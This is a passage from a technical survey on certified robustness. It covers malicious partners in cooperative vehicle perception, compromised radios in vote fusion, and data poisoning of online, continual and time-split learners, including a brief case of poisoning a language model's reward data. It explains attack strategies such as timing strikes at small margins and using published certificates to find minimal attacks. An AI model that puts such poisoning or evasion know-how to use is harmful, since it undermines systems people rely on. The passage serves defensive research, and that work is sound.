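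Liu and colleagues argue that a more sensitive defence catches subtler false reports but is also easier to turn against honest vehicles. ROBOSAC compares whole scenes, so it may not react to a disagreement about one object, but it also misses small shifts. Their countermeasure, TrustReflect, has each vehicle mark the areas where its own perception is uncertain, and the defence leaves these out when it calculates trust. This reduced the attack's success rate by 35 to 100 per cent. However, ignoring these areas may make it harder to catch a partner that sends false reports about them.

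#### Several attackers who seem to agree

If several malicious partners send similar false features, a defence that compares partners may rate them as more reliable than the honest ones. *GLST* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that defences relying on a single measure of consistency degraded severely under such attacks. The risk was greatest in systems that save bandwidth by sending only the most important parts of each feature map, because they leave less overlapping data to cross-check.

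Their defence compares feature maps as a whole, in small areas, and against the layout of the scene that the receiving vehicle perceives. With four attackers, it kept average precision at 69 under a lenient standard for how closely predicted boxes must match the true ones. It assumes that the receiving vehicle is honest, and the attackers in these tests did not coordinate their changes.

### What COMMIT certifies

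Certificates do exist for systems that combine the camera and lidar of a single vehicle (*COMMIT*; Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024). The attacker in *COMMIT* cannot send arbitrary data but can change the physical scene by rotating the car ahead or changing its distance, which affects the image and the lidar points together.

COMMIT uses randomised smoothing. It adds noise to both inputs many times and takes the median output. It also divides the range of possible rotations into steps of 0.1 degrees and tests each one. To cover the angles in between, it calculates how far the inputs at any angle can be from those at the nearest tested angle. If these distances are at most M_x for the image and M_p for the lidar points, and the noise levels are σ_x and σ_p, the median at any angle is at least as high as the lowest value, among the tested angles, of the percentile

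Φ(−√(M_x²/σ_x² + M_p²/σ_p²))

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If M_x = 0.1, M_p = 0.075 and both noise levels are 0.25, the square root is 0.5 and the result is the 31st percentile. If that percentile of the detector's confidence is above 0.8 at every tested angle, COMMIT certifies that the system detects the car throughout the range.

The table shows the share of 62 simulated scenes certified for each kind of change, with 95 per cent confidence. A box counts as accurate if the volume it shares with the true box is more than half the total volume the two boxes cover.

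| Model | Sensors | Detected, rotated up to 30° (%) | Accurate box, rotated up to 30° (%) | Detected, 10–15 m away (%) | Accurate box, 10–15 m away (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8 | 0 | 27.4 | 0 |
| SECOND | Lidar | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CLOCs | Both | 50.0 | 53.2 | 61.3 | 48.4 |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Using both sensors can help, but how a model combines them matters. FocalsConv always detects a rotated car but may misplace it, and COMMIT cannot certify FocalsConv at all when the distance varies over the full range. A certified score of zero can also understate a model's robustness. When the distance varied, SECOND's boxes were still accurate in 81 per cent of scenes under the worst changes tested.

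COMMIT's proof does not cover malicious partners, because it relies on rotation and distance allowing only a limited set of inputs, and a malicious partner can send any feature map. Smoothing could in principle cover small changes to a partner's map, but the receiving vehicle cannot enforce a limit on those changes because it never sees the unaltered map.

### Counting malicious vehicles

None of the guarantees above certifies robustness to a given number of malicious vehicles. Such a certificate might guarantee, for example, that a pedestrian stays detected whatever any two partner vehicles send.

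Late fusion allows a simple certificate of this kind. Suppose seven vehicles have a clear view of a crossing, six report a pedestrian, and the receiving vehicle accepts the detection if at least four do. The certified radius is two. A similar count works for feature maps if the vehicle fuses its own data with one partner's at a time and takes a vote over the separate results, because each partner then controls only one vote. The vehicle loses the benefit of combining all the maps at once and must run a separate calculation for each partner.

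Voting offers little protection where vehicles most need to share what they perceive. If only one partner can see behind a parked lorry, its report alone determines the result, so the certified radius is zero and a single malicious partner can change the outcome. The receiving vehicle must also know which partners have a clear view, and a malicious partner can lie about its position to appear to have one.

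As with radio votes, the threshold determines which decisions are better protected. If one report is enough to make the car brake, malicious partners cannot hide a pedestrian whom any honest vehicle reports, but any one of them can make the car brake when no one is there.

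## When does a certificate hold against an attacker who adapts?

A certificate holds against an attacker who adapts as long as the attacker stays within the corruption budget, because the proof covers every corruption within that budget. An attacker can copy a fusion centre's rule from its announced decisions, or design a false message around the defence that a vehicle uses. Knowing the rule can only change which of the covered corruptions the attacker picks.

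Suppose 15 of 20 radios vote "busy" and the centre needs 11 such votes. An attacker who controls four radios can send 16 combinations of votes, but "busy" keeps at least 11 votes under every one, so using a surrogate model to rank them doesn't help. With a fifth radio, the attacker has 32 combinations. If all five radios would have voted "busy", the decision flips only when the attacker changes all five votes. For a more complicated rule, a surrogate could help the attacker find a combination that flips the decision.

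### How certificates can help an attacker

A certificate can even help an attacker who is not limited to its budget. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Et Tu Certifications*, attacked image classifiers that publish a certified distance for every input. Their attack starts at the original image and moves towards the decision boundary. No change within the certified distance can succeed, so the attack skips past it. Once the decision has changed, the wrong decision has a certified distance too, and the attack can move back that far towards the original and still succeed. It found the smallest successful changes 74 per cent more often than comparable attacks, and reduced the median size of the changes by more than 10 per cent.

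The same paper points out that a certificate does not show whether an attacker has already altered the input. Suppose the channel is busy and 12 honest radios vote 7 to 5 for "busy", while eight compromised radios all vote "free". The centre counts 13 votes to 7 for "free", declares the channel free and calculates a certified radius of three. The calculation is correct, but the certificate covers only three compromised reports, and this vote included eight.

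Cullen and colleagues conclude that operators should keep certificates and vote shares confidential. The guarantee within the budget holds even if they are disclosed, so this advice is consistent with the principle that a defence should not rely on secrecy. A fusion centre can easily withhold both, because the radios only need to know its decision.

### What the proof has to match

The budget must count something that is hard for the attacker to obtain. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, note that poisoned examples posted online, like fake accounts, may be easy for the attacker to produce. In the vote above, the certificate covers an attacker who takes over four of the 20 radios. An attacker who can register new radios could add eleven and turn a 15–5 majority into a 15–16 defeat without compromising any existing radio. The kind of change matters as well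 as the number. For example, Rose and Oprea's certificate against 260 altered images does not apply to an attacker who adds one image.

A certificate holds against an attacker who adapts only if the proof covers every step the attacker can influence. Suppose 14 honest radios vote "busy", while four honest and two compromised radios vote "free". The majority vote has a certified radius of three, meaning that changing any three votes would not change the result. But if the centre first removes radios with low trust scores, and the two compromised radios have managed to lower the scores of nine honest "busy" voters, the count becomes 5 "busy" to 6 "free". The decision changes even though only two radios are compromised.

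Filters without a proof often become less effective when attackers adapt. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) tests a filter that looks for poisoned training examples by their influence on a text-summarising model. The filter found 90.4 per cent of them under the original attack, but 73.8 per cent when the attacker spread the poison evenly across high-influence and low-influence examples. A separate check on the trained models still flagged every poisoned one. This protection is useful, but it does not certify a model trained on the filtered data.

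The proof must also cover the phase that the attacker targets, whether training or prediction, and if the attacker can target both, it must cover them together. A prediction that is safe against 100 altered training examples when the input is clean, and against a small change to the input when the training data are clean, may still change when an attacker does both. Rose and Oprea therefore describe robustness by a region, the set of all combinations of limits on the attacker's changes under which the prediction stays the same, because allowing more of one kind of change can reduce how much of another the proof covers.

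Finally, the operator must run the procedure that the theorem describes. For their voting method, Wang and Feizi disabled every software feature that could make repeated runs give different results, and an operator who turned those features back on for speed would lose the certificate. Replacing 50 voting models with one smaller model trained to imitate them would also invalidate the certificate, because the proof is about the vote. Some proofs, such as those for infinitely wide networks, describe a procedure that nobody can run exactly.

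### Striking when the margin is small

Certified accuracy is an average over decisions, but an attacker who can wait can attack when a decision is easiest to change. The table shows an invented example in which 20 radios vote in each of ten time slots. All ten decisions are correct without an attack.

| Slot | Certified radius | False reports needed to change the decision | Cost of a wrong decision |
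|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 4 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 6 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 8 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| 9 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| 10 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Against three compromised radios, certified accuracy is 80 per cent, because only slots 3 and 7 have a radius below three. This guarantees that the attacker can cause at most two errors, but those two errors account for 71 per cent (20 out of 28) of the harm that wrong decisions could do.

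The average radius, 5.3, is just as misleading about the effort required. An attacker who sends one false report in each of the ten slots changes no decisions, while one who sends only five, two in slot 3 and three in slot 7, changes the decisions in both slots.

The attacker needs a rough estimate of the margins to choose the slots. A surrogate model trained on past decisions can show when the attacker's own readings are close to the boundary. This helps with timing, but the surrogate cannot defeat a certificate.

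Small margins and high costs sometimes coincide, as when only one vehicle can see a pedestrian.

The centre could refuse to rely on weak decisions, for example by treating the channel as busy whenever the radius is below three. An attacker with three radios could then never make the centre declare a busy channel free. But three false reports can reduce a radius of five to two. In the table, the precaution already applies in slots 3 and 7, and the attacker could trigger it in slots 5 and 10 as well. If the channel is free, the other radios lose four slots out of ten.

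### Attackers who respond to each step

A certificate based on counting votes holds whatever the attacker has learned from earlier slots, provided the rule has no memory. The usual proof for randomised smoothing does not cover an attacker who adapts. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, studied a program that makes a sequence of decisions, such as moves in the video game Pong, and adds Gaussian noise to each observation. The usual proof compares two Gaussian distributions that differ only by a fixed shift. An attacker who sees how the program reacted to the noise in one step can use that to choose the next change. The shift then depends on the earlier noise, so the observations as a whole no longer follow a shifted Gaussian distribution.

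Kumar and colleagues proved a new version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma for this case. Their budget B limits the square root of the sum of squared changes over all steps, and the attacker may divide it freely, for example by saving it for moments when the ball is close to the paddle. They show that the worst case is no worse than spending the whole budget on a single number in the first step. If the program reaches a given score with probability p without an attack, it therefore still does so with probability at least

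Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where σ and Φ have the same meaning as in the earlier smoothing certificates. With p = 99 per cent and B = σ = 1, the guarantee is about 91 per cent.

The certificate covers the total score rather than each move, so some moves may change. Earlier methods certified every move separately, and a single failure could leave them with no useful guarantee on the total. On Pong and a pole-balancing task, the proven lower bounds on the protected program's score were higher than the scores unprotected programs achieved under a practical attack.

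The guarantee weakens as the interaction gets longer. A change of 0.1 in each of 100 steps uses a budget of 1, but the same change in each of 10,000 steps uses a budget of 10, which leaves almost no guarantee at this noise level.

### When the system learns from the attacked data

Retraining can also let false reports into the training data. If a fusion centre adds every 30-second slot to its training set and three of its radios are compromised, every new training example contains three false readings. A certificate against 100 altered examples would cover the first 50 minutes of this data. The attacker could also watch how each update changes the decisions and adjust the next false reports.

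Feedback can make the training data differ by more than the number of poisoned examples. For example, a bank might learn only from loans it has approved. If one poisoned record leads it to approve 40 applicants it would otherwise have refused, their repayment records join the training set. The data then differ by 41 records from what the bank would have collected without the attack. A certified radius of ten still guarantees that deleting the poisoned record would leave today's decision unchanged, but not that the bank would have made the same decision without the attack.

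*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) presents some of the earlier theory for learners that update after every example. The learner is a linear classifier with a filter, which the defender sets using clean data that the attacker knows but cannot alter. One attacker in the paper knows the whole data stream in advance, can insert examples anywhere in it, and wants the final model to match a chosen target.

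If the filter limits only the overall size of the features, this attacker always succeeds, and the number of poisoned examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the desired precision. The slab rule that Steinhardt and colleagues studied can prevent the attacker from reaching some target models, however many examples are inserted. In the experiments, it could do this while keeping 70 to 80 per cent of the clean data. But the proof covers one target at a time, so the attacker might still be able to reach a different harmful model.

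A more realistic attacker sees only past data, can insert examples only at fixed times, and wants to cause errors throughout. Wang and colleagues give two examples in which the poison equals 10 per cent of the clean data. In the first, the input is a single number, 1 or −1, and the label is its sign. The learner can get the whole rule from any clean example, and the attacker can cause errors on at most 10 per cent of clean examples. In the second, the learner gets information about only one of 10,000 features from each clean example, and the attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples. Tests on real data showed a similar pattern, with film reviews much easier to attack than a small medical dataset.

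### A certificate for adaptive online poisoning

Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, present what they describe as the first general method for certifying a learner against an attacker who responds to its updates. The method is intended for systems that keep learning from user feedback. ServiceNow's *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning*, an account of the same work for general readers, also mentions attackers who buy web domains from which developers collect training data.

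At each step, the learner uses a data point z to update its parameters from θ to θ′. The attacker supplies z with a fixed probability ε, and otherwise the point comes from the clean distribution. The attacker sees every previous update and may choose any z in a permitted set, such as all points up to a certain length. It tries to make the long-run average of some loss ℓ(θ) as high as possible.

The certificate uses an auxiliary function λ, which assigns a number to every possible θ. For any λ,

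long-run average loss ≤ max over θ and z of [ℓ(θ) + E λ(θ′) − λ(θ)]

Here E is the average over what happens in one step, including whether the attacker gets to supply the point. Call the maximum c. At every step, the loss is at most c + λ(θ) − E λ(θ′). When these bounds are summed over many steps, all the λ terms cancel except the first and the last. If λ is bounded, those two terms divided by the number of steps go to zero, so the long-run average loss is at most c. This holds however the attacker chooses z, because the maximum covers every θ and every permitted z. The defender then searches for the λ that gives the lowest bound.

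#### Estimating an average

The simplest application is a learner that estimates the average of its data. An invented one-dimensional example shows how the bound behaves. The true average is 0, the clean data have variance 1, and the loss is the squared error. The learner moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new value, so θ′ = 0.9θ + 0.1z. The attacker supplies 5 per cent of the values, which must lie between −10 and 10.

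Without an attack, the average loss is about 0.05. An attacker who always sends 10 raises it to 0.55. An attacker who watches the estimate can raise the loss slightly more by switching to −10 whenever the estimate is well below zero. With λ(θ) = 7.3θ², the formula gives an upper bound of about 0.71 on the average loss under any attack strategy.

If the learner moves only a hundredth of the way each time, the bound falls to 0.30, but the estimate takes about ten times as long to follow a genuine change. The bound can never fall below 0.25, because 5 per cent of values at 10 shift the average by 0.5.

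In the published test, the data had 20 dimensions and the defence added Gaussian noise to each update. Bose and colleagues chose the shape of the noise using 10 randomly drawn distributions and tested it on 50 others. They report much lower errors with the defence than without it, across a range of learning rates and proportions of poisoned data.

This result is hard to explain from the model. An attacker who sees every update can allow for the noise and send the same poison as before, and the noise then only adds to the squared error. In the invented example, adding noise with variance 1 to each value raises the bound from 0.71 to 0.79. The certificate is still valid, but the test is weak evidence that noise is a good defence for this task.

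#### Classifiers and reward models

The method also covers linear classifiers trained with the hinge loss. The defence in this case is regularisation, which pulls the parameters towards zero at each step and so limits how far the attacker can move them. Bose and colleagues tested it on pairs of classes from three image collections, with 1 to 5 per cent of the data poisoned. A pretrained network reduced each image to 30 features.

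They chose the learning rate and regularisation strength using other pairs of classes. For a classifier that tells ones from sevens, for example, they used fours and nines, fives and eights, and two more pairs. They then tried three attacks, two that followed the gradient of the loss and one that flipped labels. The loss under the strongest attack stayed below the certificate at every level of poison, as it must if the certificate is sound.

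Another experiment used human ratings of how helpful and correct a language model's replies were. Developers use such ratings to train a reward model, whose scores guide the language model's later training. With badly chosen settings, losses were much higher for both the certificates and the attacks.

#### What the bound assumes

In this model, the attacker chooses what the poisoned points contain, but they arrive at random times. The proof therefore does not cover an attacker who can hold them back for one critical hour, even if they make up only 5 per cent of the data over a year. The proof also assumes that the distribution of the clean data stays the same, so it does not cover the bank whose decisions affect which records it receives.

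The calculation requires the clean distribution, which an online learner rarely knows in advance. Bose and colleagues use samples and related tasks instead, so the result depends on how closely these resemble the real data. They leave deep networks to future work. The bound applies to a long-run average, so it does not guarantee that any particular decision is safe.

### Repeated retraining on new tasks

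In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) study which attacks a learner can withstand if it trains on a long series of tasks without access to the old data. They ask whether the error of methods that keep each new model close to the previous one shrinks to zero as the number of tasks grows.

| Tasks poisoned | Size of the poison | Does it shift the average of the data? | Can the error be proved to shrink to zero? |
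|---|---|---|---|
| A constant share | Limited | Yes | No |
| A constant share | Unlimited | Yes or no | No |
| A fixed number | Unlimited | Yes or no | Yes |
| A constant share | Limited | No | Yes |

The negative results mean that, for some learning problems, no method of this type can guarantee success. A steady shift in the data looks the same whether an attacker or a real change causes it, so a learner can't ignore the attack without also ignoring real changes.

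When only a few tasks are poisoned, the defence compares the two latest updates. If they are unusually inconsistent, it discards both, because the comparison doesn't show which task caused the problem. The comparison removes the influence of older models, which might otherwise make a clean task look suspicious when it corrects earlier damage. The proved error is on the order of K²/T for K poisoned tasks out of T, so keeping the same guarantee with twice as many poisoned tasks requires four times as many tasks in total.

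The proof covers linear regression with poisoned labels, where the true relationship is the same in every task. In tests on two image collections, each split into 100 tasks with ten poisoned, the defence detected every attack. On the collection tested with a pretrained network, accuracy stayed close to an unattacked learner's. Ordinary accuracy would have been a poor warning of attack there, since it stayed fairly stable even without the defence.

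### Limits on time instead of numbers

Keeping each model close to the previous one allows old poison to persist. A defender can avoid this by training a separate model on each period's data and letting the models vote. Wang and Feizi use such a vote to certify predictions against attacks of limited duration, with no limit on the number of poisoned examples.

An attack's earliness is how long before the end of data collection it began, and its duration is the time from its first poisoned example to its last. In temporal aggregation, the defender trains a new model each period on the latest n periods of data and takes a vote among the latest k models. An attack that began τ periods ago can affect only the last τ models. An attack that lasted τ periods can affect at most τ + n − 1 models in a row, and the certificate covers every possible position of that run.

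Suppose 24 monthly models, each trained on one month of headlines, vote 18 to 6 that a new headline belongs under "politics" rather than "travel", and "politics" wins ties. If the six "travel" votes come from the oldest models, an attacker who began six months ago can at most produce a 12–12 tie, so the certificate covers an earliness of six months. If they come from the six newest models, it covers twelve months, because the attacker gains nothing by poisoning models that already vote "travel". In both cases the certificate covers a duration of six months. If each model were instead trained on three months of headlines, with the same votes, the certified duration would fall to four months.

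Wang and Feizi tested this on 191,939 headlines published by HuffPost between February 2012 and December 2017, in 41 categories. For each month in the second half of that period, they predicted the categories of that month's headlines using only headlines from earlier months. The best model without voting was right 54.09 per cent of the time. With 24 monthly models, accuracy fell only slightly. A sizeable share of the predictions was provably safe against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier or lasted up to 6 to 9 months.

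The defender has to train only one new model a month, but must use old models whose data may be out of date. The effect of older data varies by subject. When a single model learned from the latest twelve months instead of only the latest month, its accuracy fell from 59 to 26 per cent on world news but rose from 52 to 62 per cent on travel. The certificate does not cover the pretrained language model that supplied features to all the models.

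The proof relies on dates that the attacker cannot forge. It still holds if the attacker delays a genuine headline by blocking it and submitting it again later, but not if the attacker can insert one with last year's date. A company that records when its users submit data can meet this condition more easily than one that copies dates from other people's websites.

A certificate that limits how early the attack began also covers feedback, in which a poisoned model makes different decisions and so changes which honest records arrive later. The proof allows for changes to any data collected since the attack began. A certificate that limits how long the attack lasts does not cover feedback, because the affected records may keep arriving after the attacker has stopped.

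Neither limit helps against a sensor that has been sending false readings for years. Every period's model would have been trained on its readings, so the defender would need to separate the data by sensor instead of by date.
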